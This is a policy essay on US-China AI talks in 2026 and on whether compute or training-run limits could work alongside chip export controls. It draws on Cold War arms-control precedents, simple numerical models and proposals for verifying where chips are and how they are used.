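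The leaders also agreed in May to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Cold War negotiators used the term for a nuclear balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, now explains the relationship in terms of respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His definition concerns how the two governments should treat each other and sets no limit on weapons or computing power.

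### The Washington summit

U.S. and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but it was only the first of Trump's presidency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

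The two governments then published similar accounts of what they had agreed. AI is the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The two sides would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet announced the same dialogue and channel. The fact sheet also said that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

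Berkowitz points out that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other. If an American company lost control of a model inside its own network, Washington might regard that as a domestic matter, while Beijing might want to know at once. The governments can settle such questions later, but until then each can decide for itself which incidents to report.

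The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also did not want to open American AI to China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

Xi sounded more willing to regulate. He called for AI to stay under human control, and he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. But this would mean more exchange of technology, and China's published accounts of the 2026 meetings contain no proposal to slow development or cap computing power. China would give up little under Xi's position, since the leading country would be the one sharing its technology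 and China could continue its own development.

### What November produced

Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries and proposed no limit on the technology.

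Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account. Neither NDTV nor CNA reports that officials held the round of the AI dialogue due that month, so there is no sign so far that it produced an exchange of testing methods or a definition of an incident.

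The evidence for two further results is what American officials said afterwards. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement surprised people partly because he had told the APEC leaders the day before that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept rules agreed with China alone.

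Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The understanding is broader than the one Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is harder to rely on, because both governments published the earlier one and because "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that chooses its own targets.

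Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Bessent wanted faster restrictions on some of those chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured sales. Guo said the Chinese did not know whom in Washington they could talk to.

Bessent's role differs from the usual Cold War arrangement, in which separate officials ran export denial and arms control. He leads the American side on the AI channel, and his department helped direct the November rule on foreign data centres. He evidently does not think that talking to China about AI requires selling it more chips. But Trump delayed tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, according to American press reports cited by CNA, and said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Nixon was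 likewise considering the grinder sale when he left for Moscow in 1972. In both cases a summit affected the timing of an export decision, but there is no evidence that either president traded the decision for a limit on weapons or AI.

### Closer to the hotline than to SALT

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The link let the two leaders exchange messages quickly but did not limit any weapons.

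The hotline is a good comparison for the AI channel's effect on export controls. It gave neither side technology worth embargoing, and CoCom's list grew in the same years. An AI channel could likewise operate under any set of chip controls, because neither side needs a particular number of chips to send a warning. Its existence is therefore little evidence of whether a more demanding agreement could coexist with the controls.

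A closer precedent for the notification part is the agreement Washington and Moscow signed in September 1971, during the SALT talks. It required each side to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of some missile tests. An AI incident is harder to define in advance than these events were, and often harder to recognise. It may also begin inside a private company, whose managers could know about it days before their government does.

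The new dialogue has little in common with SALT, which set numerical limits that each side could check. As of early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had not agreed on a unit of computing power, a ceiling or a means of verification, and had not announced negotiations on any of them. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices might help engineers on both sides find dangerous behaviour in a model, but it would not limit how many data centres either country could build.

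The balance between the two countries also differs from that of 1969. By then the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in land-based missiles, which gave Nixon a reason to accept limits. Trump believes the United States is ahead in AI and can stay ahead. In this respect his position is closer to that of American leaders in 1963, when the United States had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union and the two governments started with a communications link.

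The hotline's history does not show that a limit will follow. SALT I came nine years after the hotline, and in that time the Soviet Union built most of the missiles that the agreement froze. The same delay in AI might leave both countries with far more computing power by the time they discussed a cap. China can also retaliate in a way that Moscow could not. It supplies many of the rare earths, a group of metals that American car and weapons makers need, so it can respond to new chip controls by restricting those supplies, which can harm the United States immediately.

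### How Beijing connects the two subjects

During the Biden years, Chinese leaders raised chip controls in the same meetings as AI safety. Since 2025 they have mostly kept the two subjects apart.

| Meeting | How Beijing treated American export controls |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | Xi complained about them to Biden |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chinese officials objected to American restrictions within the AI talks themselves |
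| Lima, November 2024 | Xi complained again |
| South Korea, October 2025 | China paused new rare earth controls, and Washington suspended a rule on Chinese companies' affiliates |
| Washington, September 2026 | China's list of results did not mention them |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account did not mention AI chips, though its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier |

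The October 2025 deal shows that Beijing can get export controls relaxed when it has something to offer. In September, Washington had extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their subsidiaries. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, and each side then suspended its measure for a year. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that the suspensions were an exchange, according to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. Both suspensions concerned trade, and neither government made the deal depend on AI safety.

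The American side helped to separate the subjects in 2026. Jamieson Greer, the U.S. Trade Representative, said after the September summit that his side had taken "off the table" all export controls that were national security issues. Xi may have seen little point in asking for what Washington had refused to discuss. But Biden's officials had also treated the controls as a national security matter, and Xi still complained to Biden about them regularly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the change "especially strange".

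Chan's explanation is that Beijing has become more confident in its chip industry since the controls surprised it in 2022. China's indifference to the H200 in May supports this, as does the statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2025 that he was unsure whether China would accept the chip and that it would not take degraded ones. But China threatened countermeasures in November, which it would have had no reason to do if it no longer minded the controls, and it still seems to care about the controls on chipmaking tools. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act was likely to be "a pretty big red line" for China.

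Another explanation is that Xi is protecting his relationship with Trump, whom Beijing regards as a check on harder-line American officials. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said in NDTV's report that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best option. On this view, Chinese leaders avoid the subject in public because an open quarrel would strengthen the people who want more controls. Both explanations may be right, since a more self-sufficient China is also better able to wait.

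Chinese officials still allude to the controls. Wang Yi said in September that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly. Washington could read the first phrase as criticism of a policy meant to keep China behind. But Wang was speaking about the relationship as a whole and did not make the AI dialogue conditional on fairness.

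So far Beijing has agreed to talk about AI risks without asking for chips in return. But the talks have required very little of it, and a government may accept terms for an exchange of views that it would reject for a binding limit. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If Congress passes the MATCH Act before then and China responds by restricting rare earths while keeping the AI channel open, that would be much better evidence that China treats chip controls and AI talks separately.

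## Could a compute limit work while chip controls stay in place?

CoCom and SALT covered different things. CoCom withheld machine tools, computers and electronics, while SALT counted missiles that the Soviet Union built itself. Refusing to license a grinding machine did not change how many launchers Moscow had. By contrast, a compute limit might count the same AI chips that the United States withholds from China. Washington's licensing decisions would then affect how close China came to the limit.

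If chip controls stayed in place under a compute limit, American licensing officials would partly decide how much of its allowance China could use. The nearest Cold War equivalent would have been an embargo on missiles against a country that bought many of them from American firms. Chipmaking machines are more like the goods on CoCom's industrial list, because a ceiling on chips would not count the machines. Controls on them can therefore affect an agreement differently from controls on chips.

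### A ceiling of six units each

In a hypothetical example, the United States holds 10 units of computing power, China holds 2, and the two governments are considering a ceiling of 6 each. If the chip controls stay, China will reach 3 units through licensed purchases, smuggling and its own production.

| Arrangement | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, controls stay | 10 | 3 | 7 |
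| Ceiling of 6, controls stay | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Ceiling of 6, controls eased until China reaches it | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both sides freeze what they hold today | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If the chip controls stay, the ceiling constrains only the United States, which has to shut down 4 units of compute while China gives up nothing. If the United States eases the controls enough for China to reach the ceiling, China gains 3 more units and the American lead disappears. Freezing the United States at 10 units and China at 2 protects the lead, but China has little reason to sign a treaty that leaves it with a fifth of its rival's computing power.

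The two policies are substitutes on this measure. Suppose China would reach 9 units with neither controls nor an agreement. Controls alone would reduce that by 6 units, to 3. Under a ceiling of 6, controls would reduce China's total by only 3 units, because the ceiling already rules out the other 3.

Whether either government would sign depends on how much it fears AI itself as well as its rival. Let each government score an outcome as its own lead, minus w points for every unit that the two countries hold between them. A government with a high w thinks computing power is dangerous whoever owns it. Washington's scores are then

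- 7 − 13w with no agreement,
- 3 − 9w with a ceiling and controls, and
- −12w with a ceiling and no controls.

With the controls in place, Washington prefers the ceiling to no agreement if its w is above 1, but without them its w must be above 7. Keeping the controls can therefore make a limit much easier for Washington to accept.

Beijing gains from either version of the ceiling, because both its disadvantage and the total shrink. It might still refuse the version with controls, because it could hold out for equality or expect its own factories to defeat the controls. A right to 6 units is also of little use to a country that cannot obtain them. The scores also leave out the drawbacks of admitting foreign inspectors. Beijing would prefer the freeze to no agreement only if its own w was above 1.

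Some American proposals for export policy resemble the freeze. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recommends setting the quantity and quality of exports so that the United States keeps about 8 or 9 times as much computing power as China. It considers the Trump administration's sales cap, based on a ratio of 2 to 1, probably too generous. The United States can apply a ratio to its own sales unilaterally, but China would have to agree to a treaty. The United States could accept fewer launchers in SALT I because it led in other weapons, and China would presumably want comparable compensation for accepting less computing power.

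### Limiting training runs instead

A limit on the size of a training run could bind both countries even if one has many more chips. Governments would measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. In the example, the United States could train one model on all 10 of its units for a year, and China could do the same with its 3. If the agreement limited each run to the computation 1 unit can do in a year, neither country could train the largest model its chips would otherwise allow.

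The United States could still do more small runs and serve more users with finished models, so chip controls would keep some of their value. China would not need more chips to use its full rights under the agreement. The level of the cap matters, though, because a cap of 5 units for a year would again bind only the United States.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, which used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Owners would also have to put any group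 of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility.

Such a cap would be hard to police. At a plausible rate of 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100, sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so groups of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not easily break the cap. Ten thousand would take 2.3 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly that size but might miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 chips could break the cap in less than five days.

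A higher cap would be easier to enforce. The same 10,000 chips would need about 230 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, giving inspectors and intelligence agencies far longer to find them. But a higher cap would also allow much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

Any fixed cap also weakens over time. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the cap would achieve what took nine times as much computing when the cap was set. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, which would take the agreement well beyond anything like SALT.

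### Breakout and warning time

Controls on chipmaking machines could make a ceiling on chips safer by slowing a Chinese attempt to exceed it. Suppose both countries hold 6 units of chips, and either would gain a decisive advantage by reaching 9 before the other reacted. If China's factories produce 2 units a year, China would need (9 − 6) / 2, or 1.5 years, to reach 9. If controls on machines keep output at 0.5 units a year, it would need six years.

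The extra time is valuable only if Washington needs it. If American intelligence takes a year to notice the breakout and American firms take another year to build from 6 units to 9, Washington needs two years. The agreement is then safe if China makes 0.5 units a year and unsafe if it makes 2, so denial and the limit are complements. A Senate that would reject the treaty without controls on machines might approve it with them. If Washington could notice and respond within six months, the agreement would be safe at either rate and the controls would add little.

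This points to a mixed arrangement in which Washington sells China chips up to the ceiling but keeps withholding the machines. China would get its 6 units from sellers who keep records, and it would lack the means to go far beyond 6 quickly. The obvious flaw for Beijing is that American firms could reach 9 units in a year, so China would have one year's warning while the United States had six years. China would also depend on a supplier that could stop selling. Neither superpower faced that problem under SALT, since each built its own missiles.

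The controls may also shorten the warning time in the long run by giving China another reason to build its own supply. Suppose Chinese output starts at 0.5 units a year but doubles annually. Breakout takes 2.75 years instead of six. If China waits two years before starting its breakout, it takes only 1.25 years, less than in the original case without controls. Output would also grow without controls, but perhaps more slowly, because Chinese companies could keep buying abroad. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, while lax ones allow steady evasion.

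Analysts disagree about how much of this growth the controls cause. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* notes that Chinese leaders saw their dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago, well before the controls of 2022. On this account, Beijing wants both to buy American chips and to build its own industry. Selling it more chips would do little to slow that industry's growth, so Washington could not regain much warning time by relaxing the controls.

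Breakout from a cap on training runs would be much faster, because a government could use chips it already had. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and write that breakout might take a decade or more if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal leaves the chips in place so that people can go on using present AI systems, and relies on inspection and enforcement instead. Chip controls would help a little by keeping China's stock small. A forbidden run that would take six months with 6 units would take a year with 3.

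### How controls could help verification

An agreement would require governments to track new chips, find the existing ones and check what all of them are doing. Export controls help most with tracking new chips, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Chip production is more concentrated than the production of nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

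Controls also make companies record who bought the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments must cooperate. The report recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because engineers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

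*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year and that might later be used under an agreement. The Commerce Department would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners. It could pick chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chip to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption would be small, because data centres replace some chips anyway. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year.

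Another check measures a chip's distance from a server in a known place. The server sends a message, the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must come from a chip within about 100 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while chips are in crates, and an adversary who controlled one of the servers could falsify the result.

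These systems would still not be enough for a treaty. An export official wants to know that a chip is not in China, whereas a treaty inspector would need to know how many chips are in China and in the United States. A registry of American exports does not cover chips that stay in the United States, which are the ones Beijing would most want to count. Washington would have to accept inspections at home that its export controls do not require.

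Knowing where chips are also does not show what they are being used for. To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors could rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with each other. The chips could then still run models that answer users' questions, but they would be inefficient at training a large model together.

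A meter on each chip that counted its operations would be less intrusive than a resident inspector, but nobody has a working version. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that developing such meters would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years. An agreement signed before then would have to rely heavily on inspectors in data centres.

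### How controls could make verification harder

A company with smuggled chips has a reason to hide them from treaty inspectors as well as from American officials. In a 2026 criminal case, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the group shipped the real servers and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

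An opinion article in The Washington Times argues that buyers who cannot get chips legally have less reason to stay in regulated channels. This is plausible, but the article also claims that one smuggled chip is enough to copy the technology, which ignores how hard advanced chips are to manufacture. An agreement could offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled chips, which would improve the count of chips but also reward the smugglers' customers.

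How much a few hidden chips matter depends on what the agreement limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying an owner. If China failed to declare one per cent of those 1.12 million, it would be hiding about 11,000 chips. That number would be trivial under a ceiling on total computing power. But if the agreement banned runs above 10²⁴ operations, the hidden chips could break the ban in about two days, assuming they performed like H100s.

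Chips from Chinese factories do not appear in Nvidia's sales records, so China's total becomes harder to count as Huawei makes more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a rule that halts production at any factory inspectors cannot track. Beijing would have to apply this rule to an industry it built partly to escape foreign control. It might agree if inspectors entered American and Taiwanese facilities on the same terms, though Taiwan's status would make that awkward to negotiate.

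Chinese officials may also distrust the equipment. The location system Nvidia is developing depends on servers that Nvidia runs, so Beijing would have to trust an American company's results. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan could only reveal secrets, but a device inside an AI chip might also let a foreign government switch the chip off. Ansari notes that such devices would concentrate power in the few states that produce chips, above all the United States, and that importing countries would resist. One suggested remedy is to require several governments to approve certain training runs, but nobody has worked out the design in detail.

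### Keeping, trading or separating the controls

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise as broadly as possible, without agreeing to any limit on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts would hold the United States to an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would ignore it. They also consider AI too general a technology to count and cap like a weapon.

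Their point about who gains is correct but incomplete. In the invented example, a ceiling with controls cuts the American lead from 7 units to 3, and Scher and colleagues admit that their own plan would give up the American lead. They accept this because they think a race could end in extinction, which amounts to a very high w. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, which Cold War history cannot settle.

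The objection about verification is weaker, because Washington also has to know where AI chips are in China to tell how well its embargo is working. But an embargo tolerates mistakes better than a compute limit does. It still keeps China behind if a tenth of the chips get through, while a single hidden site could defeat a low cap on training runs. Dodge and Hochberg also cite the Soviet Union's poor compliance record, but Moscow did destroy the missiles that the INF Treaty banned.

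Supporters of keeping the controls until there is a deal see them as leverage. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, it might prefer to race, and Washington cannot take back chips that have already been sold. Scher and Thiergart go further and suggest that strong controls, together with very good security around AI models, might make an agreement unnecessary for a while. The United States could then regulate its own companies without fear that others would overtake them.

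That breathing space could be short. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power can match the rival's present models in about a year and a half, provided it learns the same methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that efficiency gains and smuggling have made chips a poor long-term chokepoint, citing DeepSeek's cheap, capable models as evidence.

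Chatham House wants Washington and its partners to make evasion harder for America's adversaries by adding controls such as thresholds on the computing power used for training, restrictions on who may use finished models at scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. These measures would broaden denial by a group of allies, which is more like a new CoCom than SALT. The efficiency gains that weaken chip controls would also weaken the thresholds.

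Leverage also requires China to believe that Washington would lift the controls in return for something. That is hard to believe while American negotiators refuse to discuss the national security controls. China has leverage of its own. The Asia Society says China's licensing of rare earths has turned export controls into a contest in which each side can pressure the other. Critics of the leverage argument add that Washington already has many ways to press China, and that the obstacle to a treaty is a lack of trust.

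Another group would give China access to chips in exchange for a compute limit. The Trump administration has already traded controls for other things. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the administration first signalled it would license Nvidia's H20 as part of a truce in the trade war. Rhodium Group reports that the administration presented the reversal as a bargaining tool. Neither describes a Chinese promise about AI in return, so the episode shows that the controls are negotiable, but not that China would accept a compute limit in exchange for loosening them.

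Belfield proposes a treaty that would make this exchange permanent. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that accepted international safeguards on AI could import the most advanced chips. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the nuclear material that can be exported to states without safeguards. Chips suit such a bargain because they become outdated within a few years. A country that broke the rules would keep the chips it had but lose access to the next generation.

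Belfield recognises that the agreement could encourage smuggling, create an unfair division between countries and antagonise China. He replies that existing controls cut China off entirely, while his plan offers it a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024 because Washington has begun licensing H200s for China without asking for safeguards. The offer will also lose value as China makes more of its own chips. An opinion article in UnHerd says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95 to 54 per cent, and warns that a fully Chinese supply chain would eliminate American leverage.

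A staged exchange would reduce the risk to both sides. In the example, Washington could let China's holdings rise from 3 units to 6 by one unit a year, each after a successful round of inspections. If China left after the first year, it would have 4 units instead of 6. Beijing would have to admit inspectors before it received most of the chips, so it would probably ask the United States to start reducing its own holdings at the same pace.

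Controls could also continue under a treaty but target other countries. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that denies AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. They expect a limit on the two countries alone to last only a couple of years before someone else catches up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines export controls with limits on chip production and training runs. Denial and limits would be complements in such a regime, because each would stop a different group of countries from passing the threshold. But China would have to help enforce the kind of embargo it has opposed for years.

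Finally, the two governments could leave chip controls outside any agreement on AI. They did something similar in their trade truce of October 2025, which did not touch the controls on AI chips, according to *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025). Keeping the two separate is easy for an incident-reporting channel, and it might work for a cap on training runs low enough to bind both countries. It would be much harder for a ceiling on chips, because Washington could tighten its licences the day after signing and lower the number of chips that China could actually obtain. The governments might at least agree to give notice of such changes.

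Beijing has not publicly said which of these arrangements it would accept. Dodge and Hochberg say China plans to cheat, but the Chinese proposals they cite, from July 2025, called for international cooperation and shared technology, and a government could want both without intending to break a treaty. Taken literally, Wang Yi's rule against seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" would exclude a frozen ratio and probably also a ceiling that American controls kept China from reaching. Even separate talks may not stay separate, if the economist Guo Shan is right that the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips hurt the chances of AI safety talks.
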